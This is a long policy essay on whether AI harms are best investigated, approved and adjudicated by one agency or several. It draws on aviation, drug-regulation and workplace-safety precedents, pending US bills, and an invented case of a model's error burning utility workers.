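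The NTSB borrows experts from the companies involved to help with its analysis. An investigator in charge sets up groups to study matters such as the engines, the weather and the crew's actions. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions can join as "parties" and supply people who know the equipment, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis. As parties, companies see the evidence early and can influence how investigators interpret it. The board accepts that risk because few people outside Boeing understand a Boeing aircraft well enough to replace its engineers.

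The FAA also takes part in the investigation, but by law the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, may not help determine the probable cause. The FAA can therefore explain why it set a standard without deciding whether that standard contributed to the crash.

AI investigators would have an advantage over aviation investigators because they could give the model the same four-day job many times and run the longer test that the approver had left out. If the model failed that test in most runs, they would have good evidence that the approver could have caught the fault. This method is less useful for rare failures and for accidents that depended on what other people and machines were doing at the time.

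The five members of the NTSB vote on the *probable cause* at a public meeting, where they can amend the staff's draft and file dissents. In a case like that of the burned workers, a board might name the model's errors in long jobs and the missing confirmation step as causes, and the developer's silence and the one-hour tests as contributing factors.

The board then issues recommendations, and can send urgent ones during the inquiry, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. In the invented case, the approver would still decide within days whether to suspend the model or limit it to short jobs. Supporters of a separate investigator can accept this, since the board's job is to explain the accident.

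The *regulator's reply* comes last. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. European regulators also have 90 days under Regulation 996/2010, and the investigation authority then has 60 days to say whether it finds the reply adequate. A regulator can still refuse, as the FAA did over the cargo holds, but it has to put its reasons in writing, and investigators can return to them after the next accident.

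### What the no-blame rule protects

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, but their conclusions may still embarrass people. British law bars the rail investigation branch from considering blame or liability, but explicitly lets it report a cause even when readers are likely to infer blame from it. The NTSB's finding about the FAA and the cargo holds was of this kind.

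The rule would have little effect if a victim's lawyer could read the board's conclusions to a jury, so Congress barred NTSB reports from damages suits. The board's investigators may testify in those suits about facts they gathered but may not give opinions on the cause.

The bar applies only to the NTSB report that contains its analysis. Its factual records, such as measurements and the findings of its working groups, can still be used in court. Under the same rules, the burned workers could use the model's logs and the results of rerunning the job. They could not show a jury the board's conclusion that the developer's silence contributed to the accident, so they would have to pay an expert to make that argument again. The developer could not use any conclusion in its favour either.

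Victims therefore lose something so that witnesses will be more candid. That may be fair if frank interviews prevent the next accident, but most of the people who benefit are not the ones who were hurt. A government could reduce the unfairness by publishing the factual record quickly and in full.

The protection also has gaps. The FAA can investigate the same events for breaches of its rules, and the bar applies to civil suits for damages but not to criminal cases. After the ValuJet crash, federal and Florida prosecutors both charged the maintenance contractor. A careful witness might therefore say little to the NTSB, even though the board cannot punish anyone.

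### Canada's separate board

Canada's experience supports the case for separation but also shows how a separate board can fail. The transport department used to both run the airports and investigate crashes, so its investigators sometimes had to consider whether their own department had contributed to an accident. Justice Charles Dubin, who led a federal inquiry into aviation safety, recommended an independent body. The government moved crash investigations to the Canadian Aviation Safety Board, which began work in 1984.

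On December 12, 1985, a chartered DC-8 crashed just after take-off from Gander, Newfoundland, killing all 256 people on board, including 248 American soldiers on their way home. The new board investigated for three years and then split five to four. The majority concluded that ice on the wings had probably caused the crash. The minority rejected that explanation and argued that a fire had broken out in flight, perhaps after an explosion.

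Willard Estey, a retired Supreme Court judge, reviewed the evidence at the government's request and concluded in 1989 that it supported neither explanation. By then the board had lost much of the public's confidence. Parliament replaced it in 1990 with the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which also covers ships, trains and pipelines. In 2010, 20 years after the earlier board was replaced, Hiriart and colleagues cited its creation as a practical example of separation.

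Supporters of separation can point out that Canadians learned of the disagreement because the dissenters were free to publish it. A government department would more likely have issued a single answer. Parliament also didn't return investigations to the transport department, which suggests it blamed this board more than the idea of independence.

But the soldiers' families still had no agreed explanation. The board's independence had removed the department's conflict of interest, but its nine members still disagreed about what the weak physical evidence meant. An AI board whose members vote on causes could split in the same way, particularly if a model's failure were hard to reproduce. Members from rival political parties might also disagree about whether a government test was to blame.

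### The boards proposed for AI

People have wanted a computing equivalent of the NTSB for some time. Participants in a workshop at Harvard's Belfer Center on applying the idea to cybersecurity concluded that the information technology industry had no strong process for learning from incidents and publishing the lessons. A later Belfer Center blueprint is for organisations, including cities, hospitals and utilities, that want to set up their own independent review boards. The electricity distributor in the invented case could commission such a board, but without subpoena power its members would depend on the developer's cooperation.

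Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal version in September 2026. His bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Like the NTSB, the board would have five seats, of which one party could hold at most three. The president would choose the members, subject to the Senate's approval, and each would serve for five years. According to Johnson, the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would work independently of regulatory reviews and enforcement, and it would not assign legal fault or liability.

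Markey argues that companies have "little incentive to disclose their failures" and that the public is learning about attacks piecemeal. Johnson adds that developers let outside groups such as METR examine their systems, but control the scope, terms and timing. A board with subpoena power could keep asking questions even if the company wanted to stop.

The board would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, such as electricity and hospitals. It would also study unauthorised hacks that were narrowly averted, weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and gaps in federal oversight.

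This scope leaves out many accidents. The burned workers were repairing critical infrastructure, but nobody hacked anything and the model made a mistake in a job the distributor had given it, so Markey's board might have no authority to investigate. The Australian breach was a hack, but its target was neither a US federal system nor, presumably, American infrastructure. The NTSB, by contrast, investigates a crash whether the cause is sabotage, a design fault or a tired pilot. Investigators often don't know the cause when they begin, so limiting a board to one kind of cause can exclude a case before anyone knows what caused it.

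Some other proposals make the investigator less independent of the government's testers. A Senate bill published in July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. NIST's director, the Secretary of Commerce and the head of CISA would each choose at least one member. If Congress asked the board to investigate an incident involving a model that NIST had tested, officials responsible for the test would have chosen some of the investigators.

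Ortega would also have one government agency receive the reports, coordinate emergency containment, investigate causes and require developers to improve their safety procedures. The proposal draws on the NTSB's investigations and the FAA's rule-making after accidents, but it combines work that American aviation divides between the two agencies. As long as developers write their own national security cases and the agency does not decide which are good enough for release, it has no earlier approval to defend.

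### Whether these boards could examine a government test

If an AI model broke into a hospital's computers, Markey's board could investigate because an AI agent had hacked critical infrastructure. If the NSA's director had earlier placed that model below the threshold for a covered frontier model, the board's authority to study gaps in federal oversight would also give it a reason to ask whether the government's test had missed something.

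The agencies could resist an investigation. Because the White House denies that it approves models, officials might argue that a missed warning was not a gap in regulatory oversight. The benchmark is also classified, so investigators would need security clearances and a clear legal right to the model's scores, the test questions and the reasons for the director's decision. A subpoena to a developer would not produce all of that. The agencies would have to hand over the rest, and the president oversees those agencies and appoints the board's members.

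The board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains NIST, and this could create another difficulty. Coordination might only mean sharing information, which any inquiry into a NIST test would need. But if it gave the secretary influence over which incidents the board investigated or what it published, the board would lose the independence that is the main reason for creating it. The NTSB did not need the FAA's consent to question the assumptions about pilots behind the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

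A second bill followed in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers proposed the board amid a series of technology outages, alongside safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Bipartisan support gives this bill a political advantage over Markey's Democratic one. The connection with outages might also matter, because an outage can happen without a hack. A board with authority over outages could perhaps investigate the night when the town lost its electricity.

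A review board may have little power. The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board was part of the Department of Homeland Security and, as ProPublica reported, had no full-time staff, subpoena power or dedicated funding. A new board with the same limits could ask the NSA for its test results but could not compel the agency to provide them. Putting the board under CISA would also create a conflict of interest, because CISA helps run the classified benchmark.

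Congress could avoid most of these problems by amending either bill to explicitly let the board investigate government tests, give cleared staff a right to the records, and adopt the NTSB's rule on probable cause. The testers could then explain how they judged a model, but they would have no vote on whether their test contributed to the harm.

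## The case for one agency from approval to withdrawal

People who want one agency to approve AI systems and review their harms can point to the cargo-hold recommendation that the FAA rejected before the ValuJet crash. When the jobs are separate, one body may learn what is wrong while another decides whether to act. The example isn't conclusive, since a merged agency might also have rejected it because of the cost. Medicines are a better example, because one agency can approve a drug, track its side effects, change its warnings and take it off the market.

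### What the approver already knows

In the invented case, the approver's staff would begin in September with the January test results, the developer's application and weeks of experience looking for the model's weaknesses. They would know immediately that nobody had tried the model on a job longer than an hour. They could also check which other licensed models had passed the same short tests and warn their customers that day. A separate investigator would first have to request the files, agree on how to protect trade secrets and learn what the tests measured. The developer might have to answer the same questions from two bodies with different deadlines.

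The approver needs some idea of why the model failed to choose sensibly between suspending it and limiting it to short jobs. Supporters of a separate investigator can reply that they would leave the power to suspend the model with the approver. But the approver would then have to look for the cause itself, at least roughly, while the investigator does the same work more slowly.

An approver that studies failures also learns how good its tests are. After the September failure, it would add four-day jobs to the tests for every new model. An outside board could recommend the same change, but staff who had rerun the job themselves could also check the January results for early signs of the problem. They might then find a cheaper test that catches it.

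The ability to reverse a decision can also make an approver more willing to approve a product. Suppose a medicine would bring benefits worth $10 million a month, but has a one-in-five chance of a hidden flaw that costs $60 million a month. The expected cost is $12 million a month, so an approver that could never withdraw the medicine should refuse it. An approver that could spot the flaw and withdraw the medicine after one month should approve it, because the expected loss of $2 million in the first month would be followed by an expected gain of $8 million in every later month.

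This calculation only requires someone to notice the flaw and act quickly. Separate agencies could do that too, but supporters of integration think it is less likely when a warning has to pass from one institution to another.

Two institutions can also blame each other, while with one agency Congress at least knows whom to question. If a separate monitoring agency had known about the July near misses, the approver could have said that nobody warned it clearly enough, and the monitoring agency could have answered that only the approver had the power to act.

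### How the FDA divides the work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and monitors their harms, but it gives these jobs to different offices. Inside its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, the Office of New Drugs reviews clinical trials and decides whether a medicine can go on sale. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology monitors medicines already on sale. Its staff search more than a million reports of suspected side effects each year, and they use insurance claims and medical records to check whether a drug causes the problem. The heads of both offices answer to the centre's director.

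Suppose the reports suggest that a drug damages the liver. Staff from both offices examine the evidence. Since 2009, an internal agreement has given the surveillance office an equal voice on significant safety issues, one of several changes that followed the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx. But an official in the Office of New Drugs normally signs the letter telling the company to change the label. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees. The company and the FDA can then discuss the wording for up to 30 days, after which the FDA has 15 days to order the change. The FDA can move faster when public health requires it.

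Most companies withdraw a dangerous drug voluntarily once the FDA asks. If a company refuses, the FDA's drug centre, which approved the drug, proposes withdrawal and offers a hearing. The centre argues for removing the drug, and the FDA's commissioner, who is senior to the centre, decides.

Withdrawing an approval can take a long time. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, on condition that the company complete another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company contested it, and the agency's leaders withdrew approval in April 2023. The centre had approved the drug itself, so its proposal should reassure people who worry that an agency will defend its own decisions. But having one agency in charge did not make the withdrawal quick, because the company had a right to be heard. Any AI agency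 that respects a developer's right to be heard would face some of the same delay.

Congress provided a faster procedure for emergencies. If a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately and offer a hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this power to the FDA, and only one secretary has used it, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

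The FDA separates drug approval from safety surveillance internally. An epidemiologist who suspects a drug usually had no part in approving it, so they don't have to admit a mistake of their own, but they do have to persuade an office that may have made one. Both offices share a director, and the surveillance office's job is to judge the drug's safety, not whether the FDA should have approved it. A question like the one about the one-hour tests could go unasked unless someone senior wanted to know.

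The FDA has integrated approval and later oversight more closely for medical devices than for drugs. In 2019 its device centre combined the offices that reviewed products before sale, monitored them afterwards and enforced the rules. It then organised staff by type of device, so the team reviewing a new heart implant would also follow the failures of earlier ones. This gives reviewers more chance to learn from their decisions, but it reduces the separation that the drug centre keeps between its two offices.

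### Europe's safety committee

The European Medicines Agency divides the work between committees. Its committee on human medicines, the CHMP, recommends whether to approve a drug, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. In July 2012 a second committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), took over assessing safety problems with drugs already on sale. Each member state appoints a member to the PRAC, and the Commission adds six scientific experts, as well as representatives of patients and health professionals.

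For a drug that the Commission approved, the PRAC reviews the evidence and sends its recommendation to the CHMP, which writes the agency's final opinion. The CHMP can disagree, but it must explain its scientific reasons. The Commission then decides whether to change, suspend or withdraw the approval. A country can also suspend a drug within its own borders when it needs to act urgently.

The two committees disagreed in 2014 over Protelos, an osteoporosis drug also sold as Osseor, which raised the risk of heart problems. In January the PRAC, the safety committee, recommended suspending it. In February the CHMP, the committee that recommends approvals, overruled the PRAC and recommended keeping the drug on the market for patients who could not take other treatments and had no history of heart or circulatory disease.

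That doesn't prove the CHMP was protecting an old decision. Some patients had no good alternative, and the CHMP thought doctors could manage the risk by choosing patients carefully. The EMA published both recommendations, so doctors and patients could see the disagreement and judge the reasons. An AI agency could do the same with fairly little effort by requiring its approval office to answer its safety office in public.

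The European arrangement separates the assessment of harm from the recommendation to approve, but the approval committee still gives the agency's final opinion. National drug regulators also supply most members of both committees. The separation is therefore still internal, although the duty to explain makes it harder for the approval committee to ignore a warning quietly.

### Whether AI resembles a medicine

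In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, consider how well approval regulation would suit frontier AI. They define it as regulation that requires a developer to carry out a minimum amount of experimentation, with the government granting a licence at least partly on the basis of the results. A duty to publish test results would not meet this definition, because nobody would have the power to refuse approval.

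Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would work. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, but customers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or give it much longer tasks. The distributor switched off the confirmation step, so its version was arguably a different product from the one the approver tested.

They also point to deep uncertainty about what the harms might be. Drug regulators can count deaths and heart attacks in a trial, but an AI regulator may not know what to count. AI can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as the burned workers. Finally, several organisations share responsibility for how a model behaves, so it is harder to assign all the duties to one licence holder.

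These problems weaken the claim that the approver already knows the product best. The FDA knows a great deal about a new drug because companies have to test it on patients, often thousands, before selling it. If an AI approver learns little from its tests about how customers will use a model, it has less of an advantage over a separate investigator. In September, the distributor and the developer would have most of the useful evidence.

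A single AI agency might not have all the powers it needs. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the FDA and the federal road safety regulator can already recall unsafe products that contain AI. If a model caused failures in both an insulin pump and a car, the AI agency that approved it, the FDA and the road safety regulator might all have a say in the response.

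But the shortage of experts is still a reason not to create a second body, and the government's testers have had little money to hire more of them. The US government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Commerce Department's testing centre, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024. Gailmard and colleagues compare this with the $4 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. They think governments could overcome some of its difficulties by experimenting with other AI rules and improving their testing methods. That gives an approver a strong reason to study failures, whether it investigates them itself or learns from a board that does.

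### Models that change after approval

Developers replace and update models much more often than drug companies change an approved medicine. Suppose that in October the developer in the invented case offers a new version that keeps a separate record of which power lines are live. Whoever decides whether customers can use it for long jobs needs to understand the September accident and test whether the new version makes the same mistake, so reviewing the harm and approving the next product become almost the same task.

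If one agency approved AI systems and another investigated their harms, the distributor might have to wait for both. The investigator could still be studying the old version when the developer withdrew it, and the approver might license the new version before learning everything that had gone wrong with the old one. This is probably the best argument for a single agency for AI, because it depends on how quickly the product changes and would hold even if the two agencies cooperated well.

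The FDA can approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance. A device's maker can submit a plan describing how it intends to modify the software and test each change. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA then needs evidence from hospitals to know whether the plan is working, so its reviewers have a practical reason to follow the device after sale.

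For general-purpose models, much of this evidence would have to come from incident reports. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many risks depend so heavily on how people use a model that they may appear only after release. Regulators know less about these risks than developers do, and reports from developers and users would help inform them. Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary ones for lesser harms, since a very broad duty to report could produce many poor reports that nobody has time to read.

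The approver would benefit most from these reports if it could use them to change its tests, but it would also have more decisions to defend. If it had approved updates in May, July and August using the same one-hour tests, it would have had three more chances to find the fault. Rapid AI development therefore makes it more useful for the approver to learn from accidents, but also makes the approver more likely to have helped cause them.

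### The bills that would join the tasks

Several bills in Congress would put testing, incident reports and the power to halt a model in the same department, or at least close together, though they combine these tasks to very different degrees. Senator Markey's bill would instead have a separate board of investigators.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The bill's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, inside NIST, would design the process for deciding which capabilities count as a serious risk. The NSA's director and the Treasury secretary would help choose the board's members. The board would also include outside experts, some of whom work with developers.

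NIST would receive voluntary incident reports and publish them in a database, and its director would identify factors that contributed to each harm. The factors listed in the bill are the AI system, how it was deployed, and how people operated or misused it. The list isn't exhaustive, but it leaves out the government's own tests. In the invented case, NIST could record the long job and the missing confirmation step without considering whether a better test would have caught the fault. The board's conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't clearly help, because they mainly concern decisions that would materially benefit a member or their employer.

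Warner's bill gives nobody a general power to halt a dangerous model. The attorney general would enforce the duty to give the NSA access, with fines of at least $100,000 a day. A developer that had not given access would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide it. But the bill would let developers that had followed the procedure keep selling a model even if the NSA found problems with it.

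The FRONTIER Act would create such a power, but only for catastrophes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on July 23, 2026. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

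Under this version, developers would assess their own models and publish the results. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that checks developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these verifiers and receive reports of critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a verifier missed a danger, the report of the resulting harm would go to the official who had licensed that verifier.

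The Secretary of Commerce, who appoints the under secretary, could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so the September accident would fall far short.

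Under the original bill, a developer subject to an order could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the restriction, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. These checks mostly protect developers from a secretary who acts too readily. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes no similar hearing for someone who thinks the secretary ignored a warning, though self-review bias would make ignoring warnings more likely.

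Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original would have overridden closely related state laws, such as California's SB 53, but the revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not formally joined the revision by early December. If states keep their own reporting rules, a state official could also learn of an incident and question how the Commerce Department had handled it.

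Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. Private verifiers would test models, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, and the government could block a dangerous model. An investigator or court would at least have an explicit approval decision to examine after a harm, which the present system often lacks.

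The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in giving the government direct knowledge of the models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

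Evaluators inside a company could learn about a near miss within hours, without waiting for a formal report. In the invented case, they might have heard about the two incidents in July and tried the model on longer jobs before September. But if they had heard and done nothing, their own department would have had to decide whether they were at fault. The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process", but due process mainly protects the developer and doesn't ensure that someone independent examines the evaluators' work.

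The SAFE AI Act's timing also weakens its case for integration. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without the inside knowledge that is supposed to make one agency better at such decisions.

Some politicians support a power to halt models without necessarily supporting licences. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". The AI Kill Switch Act is named after the same idea. Whoever held the switch would still need test results and incident reports to know when to use it. If other agencies held that evidence, the delays that worry supporters of integration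 would return when a few hours could matter most.

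## The case for leaving blame and compensation to courts and tribunals

A model may have to be suspended within hours, but the decision about who pays for the workers' burns can take longer. People who want courts or tribunals to handle punishment and compensation can therefore accept much of the case for a single agency. The approver could keep the power to suspend a model, and either the approver or a separate board could investigate the cause of the harm. The argument for courts and tribunals is only that a body with a stake in the outcome should not decide anyone's legal rights.

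The principle that no one should judge their own dispute is old, and one of its most famous cases involved a licensing body. In 1606 the College of Physicians, which licensed doctors in London, fined and then jailed Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge-trained physician, for practising without its licence. The college was entitled to half of such fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke ruled for Bonham in 1610, partly because the college could not be both judge and party in the same case.

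An AI approver would have its reputation, if not its income, at stake in whether its tests were good, whereas a judge would have no such stake. In the invented case, the developer's main defence is that the model passed the approver's January tests. Rejecting that defence would come close to admitting that the tests were poor, so the approver has a reason to accept it, and the workers may then get nothing from the developer. The bias could also hurt the developer, because an agency facing public anger has a reason to conclude that the company deceived it.

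### What American law requires

American law requires less separation between investigating and judging than this argument might suggest. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical licensing board had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. Larkin argued that people who had investigated him could not judge him fairly. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest and can keep an open mind, so a challenger has to show more than the combination of roles, for example a financial interest or signs that the officials have already made up their minds.

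*Withrow* is usually cited to support letting one agency both investigate and judge, but the Wisconsin board in that case was judging a doctor's conduct, not its own. The justices remarked in a footnote that officials who review their own earlier decisions raise problems that the doctor's case did not. An approver would be closer to that situation if it ruled on a developer's defence that relied on the approver's own tests. A court might well allow this, though, because the approver would formally be judging the developer.

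The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally bars agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it after a formal hearing. Agency heads are exempt, so the same commissioners can vote to bring a case and later vote on who wins.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped agencies from judging some cases themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. One of the commission's own judges heard the case, and the commission imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held, six to three, that Jarkesy had a right to a jury in a federal court, because the charge resembled fraud, which juries have long decided, and the penalty was meant to punish.

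The decision does not cover every penalty. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case because those rules had no real equivalent in the common law, the law that judges developed case by case. By the same reasoning, an AI agency could probably fine the developer without a jury for missing the ten-day reporting deadline, but it might need a jury to fine the developer for lying about the July near misses. *Jarkesy* would not prevent the agency from ordering the model's suspension, because such an order is not a fine.

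Lower courts have had trouble applying the distinction. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the FAA fine Axalta, a paint company, without a jury after a shipment of flammable paint leaked. It also ruled that year that the Labor Department could not use its own judges to penalise Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, because the dispute over what the farm owed its foreign workers resembled a breach-of-contract claim.

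The Federal Communications Commission fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine because the company had not had a jury trial. Another upheld Verizon's because the company could have refused to pay and had a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court took up both cases in January 2026.

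Congress could avoid this problem by requiring the government to sue for every penalty from the start. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft published in June, would do this for breaches of its audit rules. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, would ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

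### Separate judges for workplace safety

Congress chose a middle course for workplace safety in 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes the rules, inspects workplaces and proposes fines. An employer has 15 working days to contest a fine. The department must then prove its case to a judge from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency. The commission's three members can review the judge's decision, and the losing side can then appeal to a federal appeals court.

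One example is the case against SeaWorld over the death of Dawn Brancheau, a trainer whom a killer whale dragged underwater in February 2010. OSHA accused SeaWorld of wilfully exposing trainers to danger and proposed fines of $75,000. In 2012 the commission's judge agreed that SeaWorld had exposed its trainers to a serious hazard but found no wilful violation, and cut the fines to $12,000. The judge did not defer to OSHA or let the company off, but the case took four years, ending in 2014 when an appeals court upheld the result.

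One good case doesn't show that separating the two jobs is fairer overall. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, examined the split in 1986 and took no position on whether it was better than combining them. It was more concerned that Congress had not made clear which body should decide what a vague rule meant. In 1991 the Supreme Court gave that power mainly to the Labor Department, reasoning that the department writes the rules and sees more of the problems they address. The commission was therefore most independent when deciding the facts of a case. An AI tribunal would be less independent than it appeared if it had to accept the approver's reading of its own safety standards.

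A similar commission hears disputes between mine operators and the federal mine safety regulator. After Congress raised fines in 2006, operators contested many more of them, and by early 2010 about 16,000 cases were waiting. At the time, the regulator counted only violations that had survived any appeal when it decided whether a mine's pattern of violations justified tougher measures. An operator could therefore delay those measures by contesting every violation.

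In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, whose owner had contested many of its citations. Faster hearings might not have saved them, and inspectors could already order miners out of immediate danger. But in 2013 the regulator changed its rule so that it could count violations still under appeal. An AI law could similarly let the approver act on near misses before any court had ruled on them.

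Separate tribunals are also easy to neglect. A president who wants a weak tribunal may only need to leave its seats empty. The workplace safety commission lost its quorum in April 2023, and two years later it had no members at all. Its judges kept hearing cases, but the commission could no longer review their decisions.

### How pilots appeal against the FAA

Aviation has a faster way of separating approval from judgment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues licences, and the National Transportation Safety Board hears licence appeals. One of the board's judges holds a hearing where the FAA must prove its case. Either side can then appeal to the board's five members and afterwards to a federal court. Holders of other FAA certificates, including those for aircraft designs, can appeal in the same way.

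An appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once, but the pilot has two days to ask a judge to review whether an emergency exists, and the judge must rule within five days. The board then has 60 days to decide the whole appeal. Congress gave the board more power in 2012 by removing a requirement that it follow the FAA's interpretations of FAA rules.

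Something similar could work for AI. The approver could suspend the model on the day of the accident, and within a week the developer could ask an outsider whether the evidence justified the suspension. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) shows what recourse companies have at present. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a way to bypass their safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The models were fully available again on July 1, less than three weeks later, after the company trained a filter to block the bypass. A five-day review would have been finished by then, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might not have got far.

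The transportation board has its own conflict, because its members could vote on the cause of a crash and later hear an appeal from the pilot. The board also hears complaints from pilots that the FAA was too harsh, but not from passengers that it was too lenient. The burned workers would get nothing from a tribunal like this, so they would need an ordinary court.

### When approval decides the lawsuit in advance

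Independent courts matter less if the approver's decision has already settled the case. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process for medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the approval barred the claims. Congress had prohibited states from imposing device safety requirements different from federal ones, and the majority held that a jury verdict faulting the catheter's design would amount to such a requirement. Patients can still sue if a maker broke the FDA's rules.

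A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court reached the opposite result for a medicine. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost much of her right arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, in a way that let it reach an artery. A jury found that the label's warning was too weak. Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label. The justices upheld the verdict six to three, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have objected.

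The difference comes from the statutes. Congress wrote a clause expressly overriding conflicting state requirements for devices, but wrote no such clause for prescription drugs. The thoroughness of the approval doesn't explain the difference, because the FDA examines new medicines at least as closely as it examines risky devices.

Even under a single statute, how thoroughly an agency reviewed a product can affect whether an injured person can sue over it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared after checking mainly that it was similar to an older product, rather than that it was safe.

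If Congress copied the device statute for AI, the January licence could end the workers' claim against the developer before a jury heard anything about four-day jobs. Under a law like the medicines statute, the developer would have to explain why it did nothing after the July near misses. The medicines rule seems to fit AI better, because much of the evidence about a model appears after release. It also gives the developer a reason to keep looking for faults once it has its licence.

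There is a serious argument against leaving blame to the courts. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it saved, while the FDA has to consider both. Several juries could also reach different verdicts on the same model, and a developer cannot easily build a version for each. These are reasons to give some weight to a careful approval, but only on the questions the approver examined, which did not include four-day jobs.

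The workers would also struggle to sue the approver. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that victims of an airliner fire could not sue the FAA for certifying the aircraft, because Congress has kept the government immune from claims over officials' policy judgments. Victims can sometimes sue when an official ignored a specific, compulsory rule, but choosing a one-hour test would almost certainly count as a policy judgment. If approval also protected the developer, a court might never consider whether the test was adequate.

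### What AI verification is worth in court

American legislators have faced this choice over the independent verification organisations that would check AI developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed letting developers volunteer for checks by private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. In return, the law would protect developers from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball doubts that government regulators can adapt quickly enough to frontier AI, and wants several private bodies to compete.

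The protection would cover misuse but not every fault in the model. In the invented case, the developer would probably call the missing confirmation step misuse, while the workers would blame the model for losing track of the live lines. A court would still have to decide which side was right, but the developer would have much more to gain from winning.

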